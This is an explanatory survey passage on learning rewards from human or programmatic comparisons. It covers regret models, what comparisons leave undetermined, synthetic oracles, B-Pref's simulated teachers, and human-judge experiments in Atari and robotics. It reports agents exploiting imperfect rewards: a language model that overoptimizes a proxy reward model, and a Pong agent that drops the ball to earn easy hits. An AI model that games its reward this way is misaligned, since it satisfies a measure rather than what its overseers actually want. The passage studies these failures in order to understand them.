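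People may also answer a different question from the one the formula assumes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains more reward because the scrape is penalized and the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

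Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. Let $R$ be the sum of the rewards in the clip and $V$ the most reward an agent could still collect from a given state. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V_{\text{start}} - (R + V_{\text{end}})$$

Suppose a delivery van is five steps from its destination and each step has a reward of −1, so $V_{\text{start}}$ is −5. If the van takes two steps toward the destination, $R$ is −2 and $V_{\text{end}}$ is −3, so the regret is 0. If it takes two steps away, $R$ is still −2 but $V_{\text{end}}$ is −7, so the regret is 4. The usual model compares summed rewards, so it predicts that a judge will choose between these clips at random. The same formula with regret in place of summed reward predicts that the judge will choose the clip of the van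 approaching its destination 98% of the time.

Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching online recruits a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each road surface had its own cost. After practicing, each subject compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed subjects who scored poorly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

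The researchers measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. Guessing gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.69; summed reward gave 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond roughly to giving the subjects' answers probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret predicted better but left much unexplained. The remaining error may be partly because the researchers had designed the game so that bad moves were obvious but the best route was hard to find, and a person who can't find the best route can't measure regret accurately.

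With a lot of data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, and with less data the regret model did so more often than the summed-reward model. But on the first batch of answers alone, the summed-reward model led to worse driving than random moves, so Knox and colleagues collected a second batch solely to improve that model.

This experiment is evidence about people, not about unwritten goals, because the game had a coded reward that the subjects had learned, yet their answers still did not follow the sum of rewards. Regret may not be a fixed feature of human judgment either. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or question design can influence which they do. Buying a lottery ticket, for example, is usually a bad decision, even if it wins. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a later paper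 on that possibility, notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn from.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers what happens when people judge by regret but the program is written as if they judged by summed reward. The program then learns how far each action falls short of the best one available, instead of the reward. An agent that maximizes these numbers exactly should still choose the best actions, because those score zero and all others score less. But the numbers depend on the environment as well as the goal. If a road closes, for example, a turn that used to be the best choice may no longer be, but its learned value will not change.

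### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even when a reward does generate the answers, the answers may not determine which one. The simplest example is the reward's zero point, which matters a great deal when episodes (complete runs of a task) vary in length. Suppose a robot should walk to a goal, where the episode ends. Each step gives a reward of -1 on the road and -2 in mud. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to the reward for every step.

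| | True reward | Reward plus 2 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Clip of three road steps | −3 | 3 |
| Clip of two road steps and one mud step | −4 | 2 |
| Probability that the judge prefers the clip without mud | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Walking five road steps to the goal | −5 | 5 |
| Wandering on the road for 100 steps | −100 | 100 |

The two rewards predict the same answers for these clips and for every other pair of equal length. But the robot should walk straight to the goal under the true reward and stay away as long as possible under the altered one. If every episode lasted 100 steps, and the robot stood at the goal without penalty for the last 95, the change would add 200 to every total and walking to the goal would still be the better policy.

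Knox and colleagues met this problem in their grid tasks, where the summed-reward model performed extremely badly without a workaround, on both computed and human answers. Christiano and colleagues had avoided it by removing runs that ended early, which they did to hide the task from the agent. Theorists often avoid it too. For example, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) assumes fixed-length trajectories as well as an underlying reward.

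Comparing clips of different lengths would also solve the problem. A judge usually prefers two steps on the road to three under the true reward, but three to two under the altered reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally that unlimited answers determine the reward of every step that can occur, if the judge compares all possible clips of all lengths and the Bradley-Terry formula describes the judge's errors exactly. They acknowledge that real judges give limited answers and make other kinds of errors.

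Comparisons reveal the size of the reward gaps between clips only if the judge sometimes makes mistakes, because the gaps then affect how often each clip wins. A judge who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the clips. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a perfect judge who compares the outcomes will rank winning above safety and safety above losing, so the answers can't show whether the agent should gamble. The synthetic oracle of 2017 was such a judge, since it always chose the clip with more reward. It guaranteed that a true reward existed, but not that its answers were enough to identify that reward or even the best policy.

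Demonstrations generally leave more of the reward undetermined than comparisons do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that an expert's behavior can't reveal a bonus for entering a state if leaving the state takes the bonus away. Such bonuses do no harm while the environment stays the same, because they don't change the best policy. Other ambiguities can cause trouble when a robot trained in simulation moves to the real world. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that two rewards may explain the same behavior equally well but lead to different behavior in a new environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward learned from demonstrations may be almost arbitrary wherever the new environment responds differently to the agent's actions. Ideal comparisons determine more of the reward, but they can't determine it for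 events that could not happen during training.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, examined the answers that the 2017 program discarded. A judge may be unable to choose between a fast drive and a safe one because each is better in one respect. Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as a meaningful answer and fit a separate reward for each objective. In their model, ideal data determine a single objective up to a constant. With two objectives, the data can't show which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of rewards fit equally well, although the sum of the objectives is still known. Letting judges answer "incomparable" therefore shows that their aims conflict, but may not identify those aims.

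These results hold whether or not anybody has written the reward down. The robot that avoids its goal would be equally wrong in either case, but researchers could see the mistake at once from a hidden score. Without a score, somebody has to watch the robot and decide whether it is doing what they wanted.

### What "correct" means without a true reward

The easiest standard to test is agreement with one judge. Researchers can hold back some of the judge's answers when fitting the reward model, then see how often it predicts them. Christiano and colleagues held back about 37% of the answers for each of their reward models, though they did so to limit overfitting, not to measure success. The judge's own consistency limits the score. If a judge chooses the better clip 90% of the time and errs at random, two answers to the same pair will agree only 82% of the time, and even a perfect model will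 predict only 90% of answers. The clips also have to include the trained agent's behavior, because a model can predict answers about early, clumsy attempts and still be wrong about what the agent does later. A more direct test is to ask the judge whether the finished behavior meets the goal, as Christiano and colleagues did for their novel behaviors.

Agreement with several judges can also be measured, but only after someone chooses how to combine their answers. Suppose three of five judges rank three behaviors A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But B wins 70% of its comparisons, because all five judges prefer it to C, while A wins only 60%. If every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives B the highest reward. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out more generally that standard training on pooled comparisons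 behaves like a Borda count, a voting method that rewards high average rankings and can reject the majority's first choice. A test can establish how many judges prefer each behavior, but not whether A or B is correct.

A more demanding standard is agreement with a considered judgment, the answer a person would give with enough time, information and thought. Researchers can approximate it by showing a judge longer clips, explaining the consequences or letting several judges discuss a pair, then counting how many answers change. Many changes would show that the quick answers were a poor guide, but few changes would be weaker evidence that they were a good one, since the judges might still change their minds if they learned something nobody had thought to tell them.

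## Experiments in which a program stood in for the human judge

Researchers can avoid deciding what counts as correct by choosing a task that already has a coded reward. They have a program, called a synthetic oracle, answer the comparisons, and they grade the result with the coded reward. Before 2017, nearly all tests of preference-based reinforcement learning worked roughly this way, even in papers that opened by describing people who could neither write a reward nor demonstrate the task.

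### Computed experts before 2017

Akrour and colleagues tested their 2012 method on two simulated problems. In one, mountain car, the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up a hill, so the learner has to rock it back and forth to gain enough speed. In the other, the learner sets a cancer patient's drug dose each month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumor but is more toxic.

A program computed the expert's answers "for the sake of reproducibility". It chose between two car trajectories by picking the one that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. It chose between two treatments by picking the one with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity at the end of the year.

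Since these answers took no human effort, Akrour and colleagues could run each experiment 101 times and average the results. On both problems, their method needed about 15 rankings to catch up with inverse reinforcement learning, which had an expert's demonstration from the start. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after about seven rounds on mountain car. A general-purpose optimization algorithm did not catch up on either problem in the time allowed.

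Akrour and colleagues write that neither problem has a reward function, but this is true only in the sense that the learner gets no number at each step. The program standing in for the expert needed a formula for the quality of a whole attempt, and anyone who has such a formula could train on it directly. The cancer formula also makes an arbitrary choice that preferences were supposed to avoid, because it treats a unit of tumor as being as bad as a unit of toxicity. A doctor comparing two treatments would not have to choose those weights in advance.

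Wilson and colleagues instead computed the answers from a target policy. They used four standard problems: mountain car, balancing a pole on a cart, keeping a bicycle upright, and swinging a two-part robot up into a handstand. For each problem, they designed a near-optimal target policy by hand. When the learner presented two clips, a program computed what the target policy would have done from the same starting point and measured how far each clip departed from it. The program usually chose the closer clip but sometimes erred, most often when the two were about equally close. The environment's reward was used only to grade the learned policy, not to compute the answers.

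The method learned all four tasks, but the number of comparisons it needed depended on the task and on how they were chosen. On mountain car, 50 carefully chosen comparisons did as well as more than 500 random ones. For the handstand, 25 random comparisons were enough, so choosing them carefully could hardly help. A single expert, tired from answering hundreds of questions, could not have provided a reliable measure of that difference.

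The program's answers followed the same statistical model that the learner used to interpret them, including the form of the random errors. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when its assumptions about the judge are exactly right, but it does not test whether those assumptions hold for people.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, computed preferences from each trajectory's total reward and averaged most results over 20 trials. They requested two comparisons in the first round and one in each later round. They did not tune the number per round for each task, because doing so would greatly increase an expert's workload in real use, but they did tune several other settings by hand on the same tasks. A program can make new comparisons for every setting a researcher tries, whereas a person would have to make them all by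 hand. The number of comparisons reported in a paper can therefore be much lower than the number a human teacher would have to make before the method worked.

The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues shows how common this design was. It describes a few applications in detail, including a robot arm that hands a bottle to a person, a planner that moves fragile or dangerous household objects, and a chess program that learned from experts' notes on published games. According to the survey, nearly all other methods had been tested only on toy problems, with preferences derived from numerical returns. Typical methods solved these problems with 5 to 40 preferences.

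Using a human judge in the bottle experiment limited what researchers could measure. The results are an average over five trials, and Wirth and colleagues could not tell how many preferences the robot had needed or how far it remained from the best possible policy. A program answering in the person's place would have settled both questions, but it would have needed a formula for a comfortable handover.

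Results from different papers were hard to compare even when a program supplied the judgments. Researchers changed the noise, the features or the permitted actions, so two experiments on the mountain car task might not be the same test. Wirth and colleagues concluded that the field lacked a unified evaluation framework and that its algorithms could not be compared satisfactorily.

The survey also gives an early specialist view of the 2017 paper. It describes the Atari games and simulated robots as "more complex toy domains", that is, harder versions of the earlier tests, and notes that the method sometimes beat training on numerical rewards. The passage does not mention the backflip or the other novel behaviors. Three of the survey's four authors had led papers on competing methods, so they were not neutral, but they knew the earlier experiments well.

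### What computed answers make possible

In most of their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used a program, which they called a synthetic oracle, in place of the human judge. They trained agents with it on every task that had a hidden reward, running each robot experiment five times and each Atari experiment three times. They ran the corresponding experiments with human judges once.

The oracle also let the researchers vary the number of answers. On the robot tasks, training with 700 answers nearly matched training on the true reward, and 1,400 answers gave slightly better results, perhaps because the learned reward also gives credit to behavior that usually comes before success. On the Atari games, about 3,300 answers brought the agent's performance close to that of ordinary training in Pong and the shooting game BeamRider, but it never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout.

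Another set of experiments, called ablations, removed or changed one part of the method at a time to find out what each part contributed. In these, the program gave 700 answers per run on the robots and 5,500 on the Atari games. Four of the changes on Atari required new comparisons, and three runs of each come to 66,000 answers per game. At the rate the paper gives for human labor, people would have needed about 66 hours to give that many answers, at a cost of about 475 dollars. The time, far longer than a program needs, and the risk that differences between judges could have hidden the effect of the change under test were bigger obstacles than the money, which a well-funded laboratory could pay.

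In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues had the oracle give the exact total reward of each clip, which no human judge could do, and fitted the reward model to those totals. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than using comparisons, even though an exact total contains more information. This was probably because rewards varied greatly in size, which made them hard to predict, while a comparison depends only on which total is larger. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

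Another ablation tested clip length on the robot tasks. When the oracle compared single moments instead of clips, the agents did much worse with the same number of answers. This agrees with the researchers' experience that longer clips were more helpful per comparison, though less helpful per frame.

The endless Pong rallies also came from an ablation, in which the agent received all its comparisons at the start. The reward model had learned only part of the game's goal. A rally that never ends earns no points in Pong, so the failure showed up in the game's actual score without anyone having to watch the agent play.

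Anyone who watched would have noticed this failure at once. The hidden score is more useful for failures that are hard to see, such as an agent that wins 60% of its points when it could have won 80%. It also lets researchers check every run, while people would probably watch only a few.

All the ablations used tasks with a hidden reward, because the oracle needs one, so there is no comparable evidence about which parts of the method mattered for the backflip. Comparisons during training would probably help there too, since a robot learning to flip also keeps reaching new situations, but that is an inference from other tasks.

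### What computed answers leave out

A synthetic oracle avoids errors caused by fatigue or pressing the wrong key, but its answers can be less useful than a person's. In a game where points are rare, two short clips often both score zero, so the oracle rates them as equal even if one player is clearly about to score. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that acts at random seldom overtakes another car, so agents learned slowly from the oracle. People tended to reward any progress toward overtaking.

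Christiano and colleagues hid the end of each game from the agent, and the score alone does not always show that ending a game is bad. In every game except Pong, they therefore made the oracle count an ending as a penalty, a rule that a human judge would not normally need.

Experiments with a perfect oracle can exaggerate the benefit of asking for difficult comparisons. Many methods for choosing comparisons select pairs on which several reward models disagree, and such pairs may well be close calls. A perfect oracle answers close calls as reliably as easy ones, but a person is more likely to get them wrong or give up. Wilson and colleagues recognized part of this problem in 2012, when they designed one of their selection rules to produce clearly different clips because people find similar ones hard to judge.

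### Adding human errors to the program

Four years after the survey called for a common framework, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) provided a standard set of tests in *B-Pref*. They called real human input ideal but "prohibitive", because developers could not evaluate new methods quickly with it. They also pointed out that nobody has access to a person's reward function, so there would be no true reward to measure the result against.

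Lee and colleagues cite the 2017 paper among earlier work that dealt with this problem by simulating a perfect judge. They considered such a judge unrealistic, so they made the simulation less perfect. The six simulated teachers in B-Pref all start from the task's true reward.

| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with more reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it often errs when the rewards are close |
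| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The stochastic and myopic teachers come from a small change to the Bradley-Terry formula, while separate rules produce the mistakes, skipped questions and ties. Let $r_t$ be the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The changed formula replaces the ordinary sum of rewards with

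$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,H-t}\, r_t$$

The number $\beta$ controls how reliable the teacher is. When $\beta$ is 0, the teacher answers at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it approaches a perfect judge. If one clip has a reward 1 higher than the other, the teacher picks it 73% of the time when $\beta$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $\beta$ is 5. The number $\gamma$ controls how short-sighted the teacher is. The myopic teacher uses a $\gamma$ of 0.9, so a reward 20 steps before the end of a clip counts 12% as much as one in the last step.

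Lee and colleagues tested two methods on two walking robots and two tasks for a robot arm, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The first method was the 2017 method with a newer reinforcement learning algorithm. The second was PEBBLE, which three of the same researchers had developed. In PEBBLE, the robot explores widely before the teacher answers any questions. They ran each combination ten times. For the walking tasks, they divided the agent's total reward by that of an agent trained on the true reward, so a score of 1 meant that training on comparisons had worked as well as training on the true reward. For the arm tasks, they counted successes.

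PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods worked fairly well when the answers were correct but often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. B-Pref's mistake teacher is wrong 10% of the time, which is not extreme. The 2017 algorithm's allowance for random answers implied about half that error rate on easy pairs, or 5%, since half of the random answers are right by luck.

Some departures from the perfect oracle helped. On a four-legged robot, one of the harder tasks, the skip teacher and the equal teacher both produced better results than the oracle, which always had to choose. Forcing a judge to pick between two nearly identical failures may teach the learner a distinction that does not matter.

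In B-Pref's experiments with the equal teacher, methods that chose uncertain pairs received more ties than methods that chose at random, which suggests that uncertain pairs are often close calls. The agents still learned better from the uncertain pairs than from the random ones. This is some evidence that close calls are less of a problem when judges admit they can't see a difference, but it doesn't apply to judges who guess.

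The simulated teachers improve on a perfect judge because they revealed a weakness that did not show up with perfect answers. But each has only one flaw, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that none may match real human behavior exactly. More importantly, every flaw is a departure from a fixed coded reward. No teacher in B-Pref simulates a person who works out what they want by watching the robot, or who judges the quality of a decision instead of the reward in the clip. Evaluating a behavior without a score is most likely to involve these kinds of judgment, and adding random mistakes does not imitate them.

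### Reward models in place of people

No program can compute how good a language model's answer to an open question is, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model as the judge. They took a large model with 6 billion parameters from earlier work at OpenAI, called it the "gold" reward model, and treated its scores as the truth.

The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. Gao and colleagues then fitted smaller reward models, called proxies, to 90% of these comparisons. They used each proxy to improve a language model's answers, then scored those answers with the gold model. The procedure is the same as in the Atari experiments, except that a neural network replaces the game score.

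"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" examines what happens when a system pursues an imperfect reward too hard. A "gold" reward model takes the place of the human judge, and a second model, the proxy, is trained on its judgments. When a language model is optimized to score well with the proxy, both models' scores rise at first. Later the proxy's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, because the language model has found answers that the proxy overrates. Researchers had often seen this with human judges, but collecting enough human answers to measure it carefully would have been expensive.

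The simplest version of the experiment is best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the proxy picks its favorite. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in B-Pref), and $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the answers from the model's usual ones. Formally, $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for best-of-$n$ equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

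Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The gold score rises to a peak of 1 at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers than that lowers the score, and at $d = 4$ the whole gain is gone. Larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, so the score starts to fall only after more selection. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

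Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000 and found that it fit the new results well. Such a test needs a judge that can score huge numbers of answers by exactly the same standard, which people can't do.

Researchers can use a synthetic oracle even for goals that nobody knows how to write as code. They fit a model, called the gold model, to human choices and treat its hidden scores as correct. Such experiments measure how closely a proxy follows the gold model, not how well either follows people. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work. They mention judges who choose an answer that only appears to match what they want, an error that would count as correct under the gold model.

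They also warn that reward models are similar to one another, so the results may not carry over to human judges. In their experiments, the gold model and the proxies shared the same basic design. If both overrate long answers, for example, the gold score will keep rising as the answers get longer, and the experiment won't reveal the failure. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the common precaution of making the gold model much larger than the proxies, so that it represents human preferences too complex for the smaller network to capture. This ensures that the proxy is imperfect, but its errors may still differ from those of a proxy trained on real people's judgments.

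### Two papers from 2026

Two recent papers on preference-based reinforcement learning for simulated robots still use the older design. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) developed a faster way to estimate how uncertain a reward model is, so that the learner can choose better questions. Their main experiments covered 12 tasks with a limit of 60 comparisons each. For each comparison, a program computed the total reward of both clips and drew its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula, which they also used to fit the reward model. As in Wilson's experiments, the learner's model of its judge was therefore correct.

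Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, had a robot plan its movements to reach situations its models were uncertain about. They tested this on ten robot-arm tasks, with an oracle that used the environment's true reward in place of a human judge. Their introduction gives the usual reason for learning from preferences, that accurate rewards are difficult to design for complex tasks, but each task they tested already had one.

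The table compares these experiments with the earlier ones.

| Work | Who answered the comparisons | True reward or coded measure of success | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | A program with a formula for the outcome | Yes | 101 |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | A program with a target policy, with random errors | Yes | 20 by the text, 50 by a caption |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Six programs, five of them imperfect | Yes | 10 |
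| Zhou and Biyik, 2026 | A program with random errors; people in one additional test | Yes, in the main experiments | 12 for reward learning, 5 for policies |
| Nabail and colleagues, 2026 | A program with the environment's reward | Yes | 5 to 15 |

Zhou and Biyik also ran a test with answers from crowd workers. None of the five methods they compared predicted those answers well, although all five had learned from the program's answers. Zhou and Biyik attribute the poor predictions to disagreement among the workers, since their method assumes a single judge. That is plausible, but the result also shows that doing well with computed answers is little guarantee of doing well with human ones.

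The two 2026 papers are not a random sample of the literature, so they show that the practice survives but not how common it is. Some indirect evidence suggests that it is widespread. Nabail and colleagues took their limits on the number of comparisons from B-Pref and two 2022 papers, and describe these limits as commonly reported. One of their tasks, sweeping an object into a hole, is also in B-Pref. Researchers who want to show that a new method is better than an old one have a strong reason to use the same tasks and the same kind of judge.

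Researchers also need many runs to detect modest improvements. In *UBP2*, the proposed method's success rate averaged 76% during training, compared with 61% to 63% for three other methods. To find out which parts of the method were responsible, Nabail and colleagues ran nine versions of it five times on each of ten tasks, 450 runs in total. Human judges would have had to answer a new set of questions for each run.

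In this branch of the field, researchers kept using tests in which a program computes the answers from a hidden reward, even after the 2017 demonstrations. The 2017 paper probably contributed to this, because Lee and colleagues took its synthetic oracle as a starting point for their benchmark. Behaviors without a score may still have become a second kind of test, with a different purpose. Researchers can use a hidden reward to check whether an algorithm recovers a goal that a program already contains, but they need human judges to find out whether people can teach a goal of their own.

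## Experiments with human judges on tasks that also have a score

Researchers can also have people answer the comparisons, then measure the result with a score the learner never sees. This can show whether human answers are reliable enough to teach a goal at all, and how much worse the learner does when people replace a program as the judge. It can't show whether people could teach a goal of their own, because the researchers tell them the aim of the task.

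### A robot taught in five comparisons

A few researchers ran experiments of this kind before 2017. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013), taught an e-puck, a small robot with a camera, to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on. The task simplified one from swarm robotics, in which robots line up and dock with each other. The researchers reduced the camera's view to 16 situations: five distances combined with three directions, plus one for no robot in sight. In each situation the e-puck could stay still, drive forward or backward, or turn left or right. That still left about 150 billion possible policies.

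The robot tried a policy for 80 time steps. The judge then triggered the robot's front sensors if the attempt was better than the best so far, or its back sensors if worse, and put the robot back at the start. The researchers measured success by the time the robot spent at the goal. After five comparisons, the robot reached the goal in all five runs.

The researchers served as the judges. In one run, their third answer mistakenly favored an attempt that had spent much less time at the goal. The robot then valued seeing nothing at all above every other situation, and its next policy performed poorly, but it recovered after one more comparison.

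Akrour and colleagues had designed the method to tolerate such mistakes. They assumed that a judge can err only when the difference in value between two attempts is below some threshold. In their model, the chance of a correct answer rises linearly from 50% when there is no difference to 100% at the threshold. The threshold is unknown, so the method allows for a range of possible thresholds, and a single wrong answer therefore cannot rule out the right goal.

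In a companion simulation with computed answers, the judge's error rate depended partly on the robot. A robot that treated its judge as unreliable learned more slowly and kept presenting poor attempts. Poor attempts are hard to tell apart, so the simulated judge made more mistakes when comparing them. An error rate measured in one experiment may therefore be a poor estimate for the next, even with the same judge.

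Two other early systems learned from real people. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, fitted a reward function to people's ratings of individual steps, on tasks simple enough for an agent to learn quickly. The chess program in the survey by Wirth and colleagues learned from experts' notes on published games, so nobody had to judge its play. Success in chess can also be measured by the result of a game.

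### Fifteen tasks in 2017

Christiano and colleagues used human judges on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They collected 700 human comparisons for each robot task. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as computed ones to equally efficient. In the worst case, then, 700 answers from people taught the robot about as much as 350 from a program. (The exception was a four-legged robot called Ant, which learned better from people.)

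Contractors who did not know the tasks or the algorithm judged six of the eight. Because the team was short of time, one of the paper's authors judged the other two: Reacher, in which an arm reaches for a dot, and Cheetah, in which a robot runs. Those two results therefore do not show whether non-experts can teach these tasks. Progress on the one-legged Hopper was irregular because one contractor did not keep to the usual schedule.

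The contractors' instructions for the robot tasks were precise. For Hopper, they were to prefer the clip in which the robot's center moved further to the right and, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. For Reacher, being near the dot for a while and then far from it counted as worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. Applying rules like these is close to measuring a video by eye. The robot experiments are therefore a good test of whether people can apply a given standard consistently, but they reveal little about whether people can come up with their own.

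The Atari instructions left more to the judge's discretion. Contractors first played the game for five minutes, then read a line or two about what was good, such as shooting enemy ships, and what was very bad, such as getting shot. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left.

People gave 5,500 answers for each game. In most games these worked as well as the same number of computed answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 computed ones. The clearest failure was Q\*bert, in which the player hops between blocks to change their color. Agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Those trained on computed answers eventually came close to the performance of agents trained directly on the score.

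Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap on Atari: contractors made errors, different contractors judged the same run inconsistently, and contractors worked at uneven rates, so many answers could cover a narrow range of situations. The experiment could not separate the effects of these three factors. Better scheduling could correct the uneven rates, which are unrelated to the quality of the contractors' judgment.

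The researchers also ran each human experiment only once, and a single run may be lucky or unlucky, so the result on any one task is weak evidence. On most of the fifteen tasks, though, people could teach an agent a known goal, usually with a moderate number of extra answers, and this overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

### Why the runs had no endings

This conclusion depends on the agents having learned only from the judges' answers. In the standard version of several robot tasks, a run ends when the robot falls over, and that rule can teach the robot to stay upright without any input from the judges.

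Comparisons don't determine the reward's zero point, so a robot's behavior could depend on an arbitrary offset in the fitted reward. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives every step a reward of 1. A robot that falls after 50 steps collects 50, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects 1,000, so training will favor staying up. If the model gave every step −1 instead, training would favor falling immediately.

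Christiano and colleagues therefore hid the endings from the agent. In the robot tasks, they replaced the endings with a penalty in the true reward for leaving the normal range of positions, and the agent had to learn about this penalty from the comparisons. Atari games still restarted after the last life, but the agent treated them as one continuous game.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, took the same precaution and found that it could lower scores. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that must surface for air. Their agents never learned to surface, because the extra time for shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game. With computed answers, the agent scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true score. The researchers also attribute the low score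 to the comparisons, which did not convey how much more rescuing divers was worth than hitting an enemy. A low score in such a test can therefore come partly from the precaution rather than the answers.

### Did people teach a better goal?

On two of the 2017 tasks, agents trained on people's answers scored higher than agents trained on the program's. For Ant, the researchers had asked contractors to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to consider its speed only after that. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. In Enduro, contractors gave credit for any progress toward overtaking, and the agent trained on their answers also outscored one that the same learning algorithm had trained on the actual score.

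The higher scores show that people's answers made the programmers' original goal easier to reach, which is what reward shaping is supposed to do. They don't show that people had a better idea of the task than the programmers did, because both results are measured by the programmers' own score. If people had wanted something different from that score, an agent that served them well would usually have scored lower.

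The Ant result may not depend on human judgment. The researchers told the judges to put standing upright first, and a program could have applied the same rule by comparing posture before speed. The oracle compared total reward instead, so the whole difference may be due to the judges having a better rule.

Later results suggest that human judges helped in Enduro by making up for a weakness in the learning algorithm used in 2017. With 3,300 or 5,500 computed answers, that algorithm scored 0, because random driving gave it almost no successes to learn from. A different algorithm, used by Ibarz and colleagues, scored about 1,400 with 3,400 computed answers.

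People may still sometimes have a better goal than the score. Somebody might prefer a robot that stands upright to one that runs fast. To find out, researchers would have to test whether people prefer the lower-scoring of two agents, which a table of scores doesn't show.

### Mistakes and attempts to help

Ibarz and colleagues studied the difference between human and programmed judges more closely on nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated a human expert's play and then improved through comparisons. A program judged the comparisons in most of the experiments, but contractors also judged them for each game, once with 6,800 comparisons and once with 3,400. At the researchers' rate of 750 an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours.

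Human answers worked about as well in most games. They worked better only in the shooting game BeamRider, and clearly worse in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where points are rare.

One possible cause was carelessness. The contractors gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, close to the 5% error rate that the 2017 algorithm assumes by allowing for some random answers. The researchers tested the effect of such errors by making the program err at various rates. At the contractors' rates, the errors had little effect on most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the failure in that game, but probably little of the failure in Pong and Breakout.

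The researchers then compared the learned rewards with the points in the game. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalized deaths, which did not lower the score, and the agent became passive. They also favored clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this left it stuck repeating movements that led nowhere.

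The contractors had instructions to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but they tried to guide the agent by rewarding intermediate steps. This helped in Enduro, because a car that keeps gaining on others eventually passes them. In Pong, however, an agent can hit the ball repeatedly without winning a point. Programmers who reward intermediate steps in code run the same risk, but human judges are less likely to notice it because their bonuses aren't written down.

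A hidden score also helps detect these failures. A judge who rewarded hits probably did not want an agent that drops the ball on purpose, so the low score indicated a failure by the judge's own standard too. The passive agent in Montezuma's Revenge is similar, because people who dislike seeing a character die presumably still want it to go somewhere.

Human judges can apparently miss small differences in single clips and still teach the right behavior over a whole game. In Q\*bert, the reward model fitted to computed answers reflected whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but the model fitted to human answers did not. Over 1,000 steps, though, both followed the game's score well.

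### Human and computed answers on recorded behavior

In the Atari experiments, the program labeled clips immediately, while contractors labeled new clips about every six hours. In 2023, two research teams avoided this difference in timing by using recordings of simulated robots. Their agents learned only from the recordings and did not act until the final test, an approach called offline reinforcement learning.

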